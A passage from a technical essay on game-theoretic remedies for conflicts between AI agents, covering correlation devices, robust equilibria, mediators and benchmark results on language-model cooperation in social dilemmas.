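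But in Chicken the improvement is only 0.04. Almost all of the benefit is in the shared-job game, where the job gets done 86% of the time instead of half the time. An operator who wants a real improvement in both games should use a higher *a*. Any value above 1/9 and up to 1/3 beats unaided play in both, and *a* = 1/4 gives payoffs of 3 and 4.88. The figure of 3/22 depends on the benchmark. If the operator measures shortfalls from the best payoff that both agents could have at once, 4 and 6, the best compromise is *a* = 3/11, which gives payoffs of 2.91 and 4.91.

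Someone who maximises expected payoff might choose the plain coin rather than compromise. Raising *a* lowers payoffs in the shared-job game by more than it raises them in Chicken, so the plain coin has the highest expected payoff whenever the shared-job game is more than 3/8 as likely as Chicken. Starting from equal priors, it is 9/4 as likely after one collision. The coin gives each agent 0.17 less in Chicken than doing nothing would, which seems a small loss unless the operator has promised to leave nobody worse off.

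A device also has to work when the agents don't know which game they are in. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) covers this case with a condition called consistency, which says that if agents would follow a device in each of two games, they should also follow it when a lottery decides which of the two they play. Correlated equilibrium satisfies consistency because the obedience conditions are linear in the payoffs, and a weighted average of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. Each condition also involves only the agent's own payoffs, so if agent 1 thinks they are playing the shared-job game and agent 2 thinks they are playing Chicken, both will still obey the compromise, provided each expects the other to.

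Brandl proves a stronger result about rules that select a set of acceptable devices for each game. Under some technical conditions, correlated equilibrium is the only such rule that is consistent, never recommends an action that some other action always beats, and treats duplicates of an action alike. This gives an operator with several plausible diagnoses a good reason to start from the obedience conditions instead of inventing another test of which recommendations are acceptable.

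### Why recommendations fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Now put the Prisoner's Dilemma back on the list. Claiming is strictly dominant there, since it never merely ties with yielding. No correlation device can move an agent off such an action, and the proof is short. Suppose an action *d* is strictly dominant for an agent, and a device sometimes recommends a different action *r*. If the agent switches from *r* to *d*, it gains

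Σ *p*(*r*, *x*) [*u*(*d*, *x*) − *u*(*r*, *x*)].

Every term in square brackets is positive because *d* is strictly dominant. At least one of the probabilities is positive because the device sometimes recommends *r*. The sum is therefore positive, so the agent gains by disobeying, and the device violates an obedience condition. A device that meets the conditions can recommend only *d*.

In our Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent told to yield gains exactly 1 by claiming instead, whatever the other agent does, so no information about the other agent's recommendation could make it obey. This is true even if the agents disagree about the device's probabilities. The only correlated equilibrium is for both agents to claim, which gives each a payoff of 1, the same as with no device.

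Aumann illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which taking turns exploiting each other would be better than cooperating. Two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. If a coin flip decided who exploited whom, each agent would average 3. But the agent chosen to be exploited would get 1 instead of 0 by defecting, so the arrangement would collapse.

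*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ways to get language models to cooperate, leaves out recommendations and non-binding talk because defecting remains dominant with either. In one-shot dilemmas with no mechanism added, the recent models consistently defected. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection gives each player a payoff of 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2, and the models averaged 1.10. *CoopEval* hid the names of the games and the usual labels for the actions, which may partly explain why *GT-HarmBench*, with its high-stakes stories, found so much more cooperation. Models that cooperate even when defecting would give them a higher payoff might also follow a recommendation to yield, since the proof rules this out only for agents that maximise their payoffs.

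For agents that do, the compromise device leaves the payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma at 1, while a fine of 2 would raise it to 6. Its largest regret across the three games is therefore 5, no better than doing nothing. But judged by what each agent expects before the draw, it is harmless in all three games, whereas the fine and the convention are each harmful in at least one.

The device can also help diagnose the failure. It never recommends that both agents claim, so collisions should stop in the shared-job game and in Chicken. If collisions continue, either the agents are in a Prisoner's Dilemma or they can't follow a recommendation.

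Making the agents commit before they see their recommendations sometimes helps. Forges and Ray give an example, due to Moulin and Vial, in which each player has three actions. Neither player has a dominant action, but eliminating dominated actions one after another leaves a single outcome, which gives each player 3. A device that chose equally among three particular outcomes would give each player 4. Without commitment the device fails, because player 1 would get only 2 by following one of its recommendations and 4 by taking another action. If the players have to accept or reject the device in advance, both will accept, since player 1 could get at most 8/3 by rejecting it. A distribution that passes this weaker test is called a coarse correlated equilibrium.

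But Forges and Ray point out that when every player has only two actions, the weaker test accepts nothing that the stronger one rejects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that rejects the device can claim every time and gain 1 whenever the device would have told it to yield. To prevent this, a third party would have to respond when an agent stays out, but a correlation device can't act on anyone's behalf.

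Correlation devices work in Chicken and fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although collisions in both count as conflict. In the shared-job game, they work as well as any remedy could. An operator who has correctly diagnosed a conflict therefore still doesn't know whether a device will help. The operator also needs to know whether yielding to a claimer is better for an agent than colliding with it.

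A small change in the payoff from yielding to a claimer can determine whether a device helps. If that payoff in Chicken falls from 2 to 0.1, unaided agents claim 91% of the time and expect only 0.64 each. The best device raises this to 3.67, a gain about five times as large as in the original game. If the payoff falls to −0.1, claiming becomes dominant, so the agents ignore the device, collide every time and get 0.

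## Recommendations when payoffs are misjudged or agents are imperfect

The best device for Chicken leaves an agent told to yield indifferent between yielding and claiming. If the operator's estimate of what each agent gains by yielding is slightly wrong, and is as likely to be too high as too low, half of the agents told to yield will claim instead, however small the error. If each agent expects the other to obey and the two errors are independent, the average payoff falls from 5.25 to 3, below the 4.67 that agents expect without a device.

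### A safety margin in every obedience condition

Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination*, deal with this by asking for more than bare obedience. They assume that the estimate of what an agent gains by disobeying contains a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A chance-constrained correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions in which each obedience condition holds with at least a chosen probability α, called the confidence level. This is the same as requiring that, on the estimated payoffs, an agent expects to do better by obeying by at least

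Φ⁻¹(α) × σ,

where Φ⁻¹(α) is the number of standard deviations that a normal error stays below with probability α. It is 0 at 50% confidence, 1.28 at 90% and 2.33 at 99%. To put this margin into the obedience condition, we multiply it by the chance that the device issues the recommendation. The condition is still linear in the device's probabilities, so a linear program can still find the best device.

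One device for Chicken tells both agents to yield with probability *a* and otherwise picks one at random to claim. An agent told to yield gains 2(1 − 2*a*)/(1 + *a*) on average by obeying. If the required margin is *s*, *a* can be at most (2 − *s*)/(4 + *s*). The table shows the results for σ = 0.2. In the last column, agents told to yield disobey as often as the confidence level allows, because each still expects the other to obey.

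| Confidence | Required margin | Chance that both are told to yield | Payoff if both obey | Payoff with disobedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 5.25 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 0.26 | 0.41 | 5.11 | 4.71 |
| 99% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 5.02 | 4.98 |
| 99.9% | 0.62 | 0.30 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

More confidence helps at first because fewer agents disobey. But a larger margin also forces the device to recommend the best joint outcome less often, and past 99% this reduces the payoff more than the remaining disobedience does. An agent told to claim gains at most 1 by obeying, so no device can provide a margin above 1. With σ = 0.5, this limits confidence to about 98%.

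Im and colleagues report the same trade-off in a simulation where three queues of air taxis compete for two landing sites. At intermediate confidence levels, their method reduced the realised cost by 30–35% compared with an ordinary correlated equilibrium computed as if the estimated payoffs were correct. At higher levels the cost rose again, even though disobedience kept falling towards zero.

They also propose a measure of which uncertainty is most worth resolving. For each obedience condition, it multiplies three quantities: the size of the uncertainty, the chance that the device issues the recommendation the condition covers, and the condition's shadow price, which is how much the best achievable outcome would improve if the condition were slightly looser. In the Chicken example, the condition on claiming has some slack, so its shadow price is zero, and the operator should instead find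 out how tempted an agent is to claim when told to yield. In the simulation, removing the margins from five conditions chosen by this measure lowered the cost by up to about 4.5%, which was better than choosing conditions at random, by uncertainty alone or by shadow price alone. But the test left the estimates unchanged, whereas a real investigation might show that an estimate was wrong.

Under the cost function as printed, the lowest-cost plan at the congestion level behind the simulation's 35% figure gives each site to exactly one queue. Any queue that disobeyed this plan would lose at least 5 minutes, while σ was never above 1.6 minutes. Errors of that size should almost never cause disobedience, so it isn't clear what the safety margins were correcting. The Chicken example shows that the general trade-off doesn't depend on this simulation, but I would want someone to rerun the published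 code before relying on the 35% figure.

The linear program also becomes too big when there are many agents. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026) offers a shortcut, which is to find joint actions from which no agent would want to depart, at the chosen confidence, and let the device randomise only among those. In a simulation of five airlines deciding which aircraft should leave the gate, the full program exceeded its four-minute limit at nine aircraft, while the shortcut stayed within it at fourteen. In Chicken, however, the only joint actions that qualify have one agent claiming and the other yielding, so the shortcut can do no better than a plain coin toss between them.

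The analysis so far covers noise around a known game, but not doubt about which game the agents are playing. Going from Chicken to the Prisoner's Dilemma changes the gain from yielding to a claimer from 2 to −1 and leaves the comparison against a yielder unchanged. With σ = 0.2, a change of 3 is 15 standard deviations, so the method treats it as practically impossible, although the operator may think it the most likely explanation of the collision. Raising σ to 3 would make such a change plausible, but then no device for Chicken could reach more than 63% confidence. The error model also shifts all of an agent's comparisons by the same amount, whereas switching between these two games changes only one of them.

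If it is unclear whether the agents are playing Chicken or the shared-job game, it is better to use a device that meets the obedience conditions of both, as the compromise device does. That device also happens to have a margin of at least 1 in each game, so it tolerates ordinary payoff errors too.

### Asking the agents for their payoffs

An operator who doesn't know the payoffs could ask the agents, but the obvious way to use their reports gives them a reason to lie. The operator would compute an equilibrium of the game that the reports describe and recommend to each agent its part. In Chicken, an agent could pretend that it would rather crash than yield to a claimer. The only equilibrium of the reported game has that agent claiming and the other yielding, so the liar gets 7.

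Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, show how to remove most of this temptation when there are many agents and each has little influence on any other. Their mediator has no power to enforce anything and needs no prior probabilities for the agents' payoffs. It relies on a property called joint differential privacy, which means that changing one agent's report hardly changes the recommendations that all the other agents receive. Formally, for any set *B* of recommendations to the others, and any two reports that agent *i* might make,

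P(*B* | first report) ≤ e^ε P(*B* | second report) + δ,

with ε and δ small. The agent's own recommendation can still depend heavily on its own report, as it has to if the recommendation is to suit that agent.

Suppose that, except with probability β, the mediator finds an equilibrium in which no agent can gain more than η by departing, and that no payoff exceeds *U*. If the others are honest and obedient, an agent can then gain at most η + *U*(ε + δ + β) by misreporting or disobeying. An honest, obedient agent is already within η of its best payoff. A false report barely changes what the others do, so even a perfect response to their new actions would bring little more.

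The guarantee covers false reports only in congestion games, where an agent's payoff depends on how many agents use each facility it chooses. In other large games, the mediator must be able to verify the reports, and an agent's only alternative is to stay out. This is because in congestion games the mediator recommends an approximate Nash equilibrium, so obeying is close to the best response to what the others actually do, and extra information wouldn't help. In general games it recommends a correlated equilibrium, where obeying is best only given what the agent knows, so an agent could gain by lying to get a recommendation that reveals more about the others.

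For general games with payoffs between 0 and 1, the possible gain from departing shrinks as the number of agents *n* grows, roughly in proportion to √(*k* log *n*)/*n*^(1/4), where *k* is the number of actions. Halving it takes about sixteen times as many agents. With two actions, the expression is 0.43 for 10,000 agents and 0.17 for a million, but it omits constants and further logarithmic factors. The theorem gives no useful bound for two agents in Chicken, where one agent's choice can change the other's payoff by the full range of 7.

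Even in a large fleet, asking agents for their payoffs would identify the cause of the failure but might not fix it. Kearns and colleagues guarantee only that their mediator selects an approximate equilibrium, which may be a bad one. If honest reports describe a game in which claiming is dominant by a clear margin, the mediator will mostly recommend claiming.

### When people follow recommendations

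So far, each agent has expected the others to obey their recommendations. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) tested what happens when people have to judge for themselves whether others will obey. In their experiment, 192 subjects played Chicken for money against changing opponents. Each player got 0 if both claimed and 7 if both yielded. If only one claimed, that player got 9 and the other got 3. Each subject played 20 rounds with private recommendations and 20 without. The experimenters announced the device's probabilities and used a quiz to make sure subjects knew they could ignore its recommendations.

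Each subject faced one of four devices. Three were correlated equilibria, including one that sometimes recommended a collision. The fourth had an 80% chance of recommending that both players yield. Players would have earned the most if everyone had followed it, but anyone told to yield had a good reason to claim instead.

| Device | Payoff if all obey | Recommendations followed | Rate expected if subjects ignored them | Actual payoff |
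|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Plain coin | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Collision recommended 20% of the time | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Both told to yield 80% of the time | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |
| None | – | – | – | 5.39 |

The subjects clearly responded to the first two devices. They were not simply obeying, since with the fourth device they followed about 75% of recommendations to yield in the early rounds but only a little over half by the end. But the first two devices hardly raised payoffs, and the payoff differences among the four devices were not statistically significant. The plain coin gave slightly higher payoffs than equal thirds, although in theory it should give lower ones.

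Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people follow a correlated equilibrium only if it pays more than the available Nash equilibria. Doubt about the other player may also explain the pattern. With these payoffs, claiming is worthwhile only if the other player claims less than 40% of the time. Under the plain coin or equal thirds, a player told to claim knows that the other was told to yield, so obeying is worthwhile if the other obeys at least 60% of the time. Under the device that recommends collisions, there is a 1/3 chance that the other was also told to claim. If the other disobeys both recommendations equally often, obeying is worthwhile only if the other obeys at least 80% of the time. Subjects' actual obedience exceeded 60% for the first two devices but was far below 80% for the third. A device can therefore satisfy every obedience condition and still fail because people don't trust each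 other enough to follow it.

For a plain coin in the running games, the corresponding threshold is 2/3 in Chicken and 1/2 in the shared-job game. Subjects with the plain coin followed 57% of recommendations to claim and 78% of recommendations to yield. At those rates, agents using the coin would get 2.15 in the shared-job game, barely above the unaided 2, and 4.44 in Chicken, below the unaided 4.67. Agents that know they share an objective would probably obey more often, but the coin's benefit disappears quickly when agents ignore some recommendations.

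The best evidence on the role of doubt comes from Cason and Sharma's *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (2007). In their version of Chicken, each player earned 3 if both claimed and 39 if both yielded. If only one claimed, that player earned 48 and the other earned 9. A quarter of the time, the device told both players to yield; otherwise it told one to claim and the other to yield. According to Duffy and Feltovich, subjects in the main treatment followed roughly 80% of recommendations and earned well above the mixed equilibrium, but less than they would have if everyone had followed every recommendation.

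Cason and Sharma found subjects reluctant to follow certain recommendations. Their device had no safety margin, because a player told to yield expected 21 from either yielding or claiming even if the other player was certain to obey. If the other player sometimes did the opposite of what it was told, claiming was better. When subjects instead played against robots that always followed recommendations, the subjects did too. They did so even when another person received the robot's earnings, so feelings about another person's payoff can't explain the earlier reluctance. Cason and Sharma conclude that the subjects had not known what the other players expected to happen.

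Publishing the device's probabilities doesn't remove this doubt, because ignoring the device is also an equilibrium. If everyone else ignores it, an agent has no reason to follow it. Duffy, Lai and Lim similarly note in *Coordination via correlation* (2017) that a correlation device adds equilibria, which makes the problem of choosing among them worse.

### Learning agents and the wrong kind of regret

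Software agents can learn to ignore a device too. In a student dissertation, *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*, Sampat (2026) trained pairs of small neural networks on a stream of coordination games. Each network received the payoffs and a private recommendation, then chose a probability for each action. Each was trained to reduce its own regret, which is how much more it could have got from its best single action against the other's strategy.

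The networks learned to play the same action regardless of the recommendation, and none of the test games counted as a success. Making the signal more prominent didn't help, nor did changing the network to make it combine the signal with the payoffs. Starting training with games in which following the recommendations gave both players a higher payoff than any Nash equilibrium raised the success rate to 43%, but most networks stopped following the recommendations when training moved on to other games.

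Sampat attributes the failure to the training objective, personal regret, which is zero at any Nash equilibrium, including one in which both networks ignore the mediator. Sampat replaced it with obedience regret, which turns the obedience condition into a training target by measuring, for each recommendation separately, how much an agent could gain by switching to another action. Across 100 checkpoints, each tested on 100 new games, the networks then succeeded in 79% of games on average. Success meant that both networks responded to the signal and that the recommended action was always the most likely one.

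The result is encouraging, but it doesn't quite show that the new objective taught obedience. The formula, as written in the dissertation, compares the recommended action with the alternatives but not with the network's own choice. A score of zero therefore means that a recommendation is worth following, but the network may still not follow it. This might explain why the score was already zero at the first checkpoint while about a fifth of the test games kept failing. The tests also used coordination games, which are closer to the shared-job game than to Chicken.

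It is hard to say how far this applies to language models, which learn from very different objectives. The odd-and-even rule that stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash from deadlocking shows that a model can follow an instruction about who goes first. But that rule never changed, so it doesn't show whether a model would follow a private recommendation that changes from one encounter to the next.

An operator who can't retrain the agents could instead use payments to get them to follow the device. For a plain coin in Chicken, the operator promises slightly more than 2 to an agent that claims as told if the other also claims, and slightly more than 1 to an agent that yields as told if the other also yields. Obeying is then best whatever the other agent does, and if both obey, the operator pays nothing.

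*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general method. The method assumes only that the agents' average regret goes to zero over time, with the advice counted as part of what each agent observes. In one-shot games played repeatedly, a mediator can steer the agents to a chosen correlated equilibrium with payments whose average also goes to zero, roughly as one over the fourth root of the number of rounds. Total payments can't stay below a fixed budget forever, because the mediator must keep adding small rewards for obedience. In some games the best equilibrium is mixed, and the mediator can't steer agents to it with payments alone, without advice.

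The payments fall to zero only because the target is an equilibrium. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the operator would have to pay each agent more than 1 in every encounter to sustain it.

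## Mediators that act for the agents who delegate to them

A third party can sustain mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma without paying the agents, if the agents let it act for them. Drivers can already do something similar by letting a navigation app choose their route, and the app can then coordinate everyone who does so.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) describe such a mediator as a reliable entity that can ask agents for the right to play on their behalf, behaves in a prespecified way, and can't force anyone to accept. They developed the theory in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) restates the formal definition. The mediator has a set of messages it accepts from each agent and, for every group of delegators, a probability distribution over that group's joint actions. An agent that sends no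 message acts for itself. A minimal mediator accepts only one message, meaning "act for me".

With two agents, a minimal mediator's plan specifies what it does if both delegate and what it does if only one does. The operator publishes the full plan in advance. The plan is a mediated equilibrium if neither agent gains by refusing while the other delegates.

Acting for the agents who delegate gives a mediator two advantages over a correlation device. First, an agent that has delegated can't ignore a recommendation to yield and claim instead. Recommendations fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma because agents can do this. Second, the mediator can choose an agent's action based on whether the other agent also delegated.

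### A plan for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the same plan in the wrong game

Suppose the mediator yields for both agents if both delegate, and claims for a lone delegator. Under this mutual-yield plan, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets these payoffs:

| Own choice | Other claims | Other yields | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Yield | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Delegate | 1 | 7 | 6 |

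If the other agent delegates, an agent gets 6 by delegating and at most 1 by refusing, so delegation by both is an equilibrium. If the other agent refuses, an agent loses nothing by delegating, because the mediator then claims for it, as it would have done itself. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant: never worse than any other choice and sometimes better. The plan also works in Chicken, where both agents get 6 if they delegate and an agent that refuses alone gets at most 2.

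In the shared-job game, the same plan gives a payoff of 0 when both agents delegate, because both yield and nobody runs the job. The operator who wrote the plan assumed a conflict, and the mediator follows the plan even though that assumption is wrong here.

The harm this does depends on whether the agents use their right to refuse. In the shared-job game, delegating under this plan has the same payoffs as claiming, which are 0 against an agent that claims or delegates and 4 against an agent that yields. Agents that know the game have in effect gained a second way to claim. In the symmetric equilibrium, they still yield half the time and have an expected payoff of 2, as they would without a mediator. A fine of 2 lowers the expected payoff to 1 because agents can't opt out of a fine.

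But the right to refuse protects only agents that know which game they are in. An agent that shares the operator's uncertainty after one collision, and so gives the shared-job game a probability of 18%, would expect to do better by delegating if the other agent delegates. So would an agent whose principal has made delegation the default. If the game is the shared job and both agents delegate, both get 0 every time, with no collisions to alert the operator.

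### Two plans that hedge

Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every symmetric game, where swapping the agents' roles just swaps their payoffs, has a mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. All three running games are symmetric, so an operator who knows the game can find a plan that gives each agent the best joint payoff of 4, 6 or 6. The difficulty is finding one plan that works for all three games.

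If both agents delegate, Plan 1 flips a coin to decide who claims. If only one delegates, it claims for that agent. Under Plan 2, if both delegate, both yield with probability 5/13, only the first agent claims with probability 4/13, and only the second claims with probability 4/13. If only one delegates, Plan 2 flips a coin to choose between Claim and Yield for that agent.

We can check whether agents will delegate by comparing what each gets when both delegate with the most it could get by refusing alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma under Plan 2, a delegator gets 6 with probability 5/13, 7 with probability 4/13 and 0 with probability 4/13, for an average of 58/13, or about 4.46. An agent that refuses and claims is equally likely to face a claim or a yield, so it averages (1 + 7)/2 = 4. The other figures are calculated the same way.

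| | Shared job | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1, both delegate | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Plan 1, best payoff from refusing alone | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Plan 2, both delegate | 2.46 | 5.08 | 4.46 |
| Plan 2, best payoff from refusing alone | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Delegation by both agents is an equilibrium in all three games under both plans. Under Plan 1, refusing ties with delegating in the shared-job game because an agent can refuse and yield, knowing that the mediator will claim for the other. This is harmless if one agent does it, but if both do, the job doesn't get done. The operator can break the tie by having the mediator claim for a lone delegator only 90% of the time. Refusing then gives an agent at most 3.6 in the shared-job game, 2.4 in Chicken and 1.6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so delegating is strictly better in each.

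Under Plan 2, the mediator must flip a coin when it acts for a lone delegator, because neither fixed action works in all three games. If the mediator always claimed, an agent in the shared-job game could refuse to delegate, yield and get 4. If it always yielded, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma could refuse to delegate, claim and get 7. Delegation is an equilibrium in all three games only if the mediator claims for a lone delegator between about 42% and 62% of the time.

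The 5/13 comes from the measure of regret. Let *a* be the probability that both agents yield. The plan falls short of the best joint payoff by 4*a* in the shared-job game and by 2.5 − 2.5*a* in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two shortfalls are equal, at about 1.54, when *a* = 5/13. Any other value of *a* would make one of them larger.

| Remedy | Shared job | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma | Largest shortfall from 4, 6, 6 |
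|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4.67 | 1 | 5 |
| Fine of 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Compromise correlation device | 3.45 | 4.70 | 1 | 5 |
| Mutual-yield plan, both delegate | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Plan 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Plan 2 | 2.46 | 5.08 | 4.46 | 1.54 |

Plan 2 is the only remedy in the table that improves on doing nothing in every game. Plan 1 makes agents in Chicken slightly worse off, by 0.17. Both plans treat the agents equally before the draw, but if the mediator then makes an agent yield to a claimer, that agent may get less than it would have without a mediator.

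Plan 2 protects against large mistakes, but it gives up a lot of expected payoff if the operator has usable probabilities. After one collision and with equal priors, its expected payoff is 4.14, compared with 5.08 for the fine and 4.90 for the mutual-yield plan, even if agents in the shared-job game always delegate and get 0. If the agents have one owner and the shared-job game is 64% likely, Plan 1 is best at 3.86, and Plan 2 gets 3.20. Plan 2 therefore suits an operator who can't say which game is more likely, or who must avoid a large mistake in every game.

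Plan 2 tolerates a fairly large error in the temptation to claim, even though delegating beats refusing by only 0.46 in two of the games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, delegation remains an equilibrium as long as claiming against a yielder is worth no more than 9.4, while the fine of 2 stops working at 8. Delegation tolerates more because a delegator is sometimes the one that claims, so it shares in the larger prize.

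In Monderer and Tennenholtz's strong mediated equilibrium, no group of agents can depart together and all benefit. The mutual-yield plan meets this standard in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, because no joint action gives both agents more than 6. Plans 1 and 2 don't, because both agents would do better if they refused the mediator and yielded, which would give them 6 each. That wouldn't be easy to arrange, since each agent, once outside the mediator, would gain by claiming while the other yielded.

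### Mediators with more information

The operator may not know which game the agents are in, but the agents often do, and a mediator that accepts more than one message lets them report this. Suppose each delegator reports either "one job" or "separate jobs". If both report one job, the mediator flips a coin to decide which agent claims. If both report separate jobs, it yields for both. If the reports differ, it claims for both. If only one agent delegates, the mediator flips Plan 2's coin for that agent.

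When both agents tell the truth, they each get 4 in the shared-job game and 6 in the other two. Depending on the game, an agent that lies alone gets 0, 0 or 1, and one that refuses alone gets at most 2, 4 or 4. Honest delegation is therefore an equilibrium in all three games and gives the best joint payoff in each. Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that a minimal mediator can implement any mediated equilibrium, but their result assumes a known game. Messages are useful here because the mediator has to act without knowing the game.

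This arrangement relies on both agents knowing the same thing, so that each report can be checked against the other. It also has a worse equilibrium in Chicken, in which both agents report one job and settle for the coin toss. Peleg and Procaccia study a harder version of the problem, in which a mediator must achieve a given social goal for every possible set of preferences, and every equilibrium must be consistent with that goal. They characterise exactly which goals a mediator can achieve in this sense when groups of agents can also deviate together.

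A mediator can also use information about what the agents would have done. *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, had already distinguished mediators by the information available to them and compared the power of different types. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), every agent submits an action and says whether it wants to delegate. If fewer than two agents delegate, the submitted actions stand. Otherwise, the mediator calculates what each delegator would have got from the submitted actions. It then chooses actions for the delegators that maximise their total payoff without giving any of them less than that amount.

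If two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma both submit Claim and delegate, their submitted actions would give them 1 each, so the mediator has both play Yield instead and each gets 6. If one submits Yield and the other Claim, the mediator changes nothing, because no other outcome gives the claimer at least 7. Submitting Claim and delegating is therefore an equilibrium. In the shared-job game, if the submitted actions would cause a collision or leave the server idle, the mediator changes them so that a job gets finished.

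This mediator has to be given the payoffs, so it requires a diagnosis, but a wrong diagnosis does little harm in the running games. If the shared-job game is misdiagnosed as a Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator replaces collisions with mutual yielding, which is just as bad, and leaves every successful split of roles unchanged, so the agents are no worse off than without it. If the Prisoner's Dilemma is misdiagnosed as the shared-job game and the mediator breaks ties with a coin, it replaces a collision with one agent claiming and the other yielding. The average payoff rises from 1 to 3.5, but the agent that has to yield gets 0 and loses the protection it was promised.

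McAleer and colleagues tested what happens when the mediator misjudges what agents want. In a simulation based on Yelp reviews, agents booked tables at 300 restaurants of limited capacity, and the mediator could only estimate their tastes from public ratings. When the ratings captured everything the agents cared about, the mediator did nearly as well as a central planner that assigned every table. When private tastes mattered much more than the ratings, total reward was still higher than with no mediator and much higher than under the planner, which often sent agents to restaurants they didn't want. McAleer and colleagues attribute this difference to the agents' right to opt out. An operator who is unsure what caused a failure may also choose the wrong remedy, and so has the same reason to make it voluntary.

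### Mediators that learn their plan

A mediator could also learn its plan by trial and error, alongside the agents. Ivanov and colleagues trained both with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Their "naive" mediator maximises the total reward of the agents who delegate to it. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, agents without a mediator almost never cooperated. With the naive mediator, they delegated about 96% of the time. The mediator learned the mutual-yield plan without being programmed to follow it, cooperating for both agents when both delegated and defecting for a lone delegator.

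The naive mediator failed when there were more than two agents. In a public goods game, each agent chooses whether to pay one unit into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all the agents. With three agents and a multiplier of 2, the naive mediator paid in for any two that delegated, so the third could refuse to delegate and still collect its share without paying. With ten agents, delegation occurred only 16% of the time and the pot stayed almost empty.

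Ivanov and colleagues solved this by adding two constraints. On average, an agent that delegates has to do at least as well as it would by refusing, and an agent that refuses must not do better than it would by delegating. With three agents, the best such mediator would in theory contribute 75% of the time when only two delegate, which is just low enough to leave the third agent with no reason to stay out. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time. With ten agents, delegation rose to 96% and the average reward rose from almost nothing to 83% of the maximum.

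Another of their experiments shows why a mediator should not maximize only the total reward. They gave the second player in a Prisoner's Dilemma an extra action that reduces its own payoff to 0 but gives the first player 5. The total is then 5, compared with 4 when both cooperate. The naive mediator learned to choose this action for the second player, and the second player learned never to delegate. Shutting one agent down in Chicken has the same defect, but the agent cannot refuse a shutdown. The constrained mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the extra action about 40%, and both players almost always delegated. Their combined reward was about 4.35, compared with a theoretical maximum of 4.5 under the constraints.

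Reaching the full 5 would require the first player to compensate the second. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) proves that a mediator can use payments between players to support the outcome with the highest total payoff in any finite game, without outside money. The mediator presents a payment schedule and a set of prescribed strategies as a single binding offer, which each player can accept or decline as a whole. The payments help when the game is lopsided, but they add nothing in the running games once the operator knows which game it is, because a plan without payments already reaches the best total.

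Longer commitments can also help. Ivanov and colleagues ran a ten-turn public goods game with three agents. The constrained mediator achieved 48% of the maximum reward when agents could join or leave at every turn, and 99% when they had to decide once for all ten turns. With a long commitment, delegating only has to benefit an agent on average, even if it loses on some turns. An operator could similarly ask agents to delegate for a week at a time, so that they don't leave whenever an encounter looks bad for them.

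A learning mediator can be trained without first diagnosing the failure, but it needs rewards to learn from. Ivanov and colleagues gave their mediator access to every agent's rewards during training. The log available to the test server's operator doesn't include those rewards.

### What language models do with a mediator

Tewolde and colleagues found no earlier tests of mediation with language models, and included mediation in their *CoopEval* benchmark. They tested six models, all from 2025 or earlier: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, GPT-4o, and the smaller open-weight Qwen3-30B. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every possible match-up three times.

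The models played four social dilemmas, games in which pursuing individual gain leaves everyone worse off. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma; a three-player public goods game; the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers keep undercutting each other's prices; and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest with another who may keep the proceeds.

The models designed the mediators themselves. Each proposed a plan stating which action the mediator would take for each possible number of delegators. The models then voted on the proposals and played the game with the winning mediator available. They chose contracts in a similar way. Each model proposed payments between the players for each action, and the winning contract took effect only if everyone signed it. The benchmark also covered repeated games with the same partner and games with changing partners whose past behaviour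 was visible.

The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of simulated selection, which starts with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly gives more weight to those that earn more.

| Mechanism | Average over the six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
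| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

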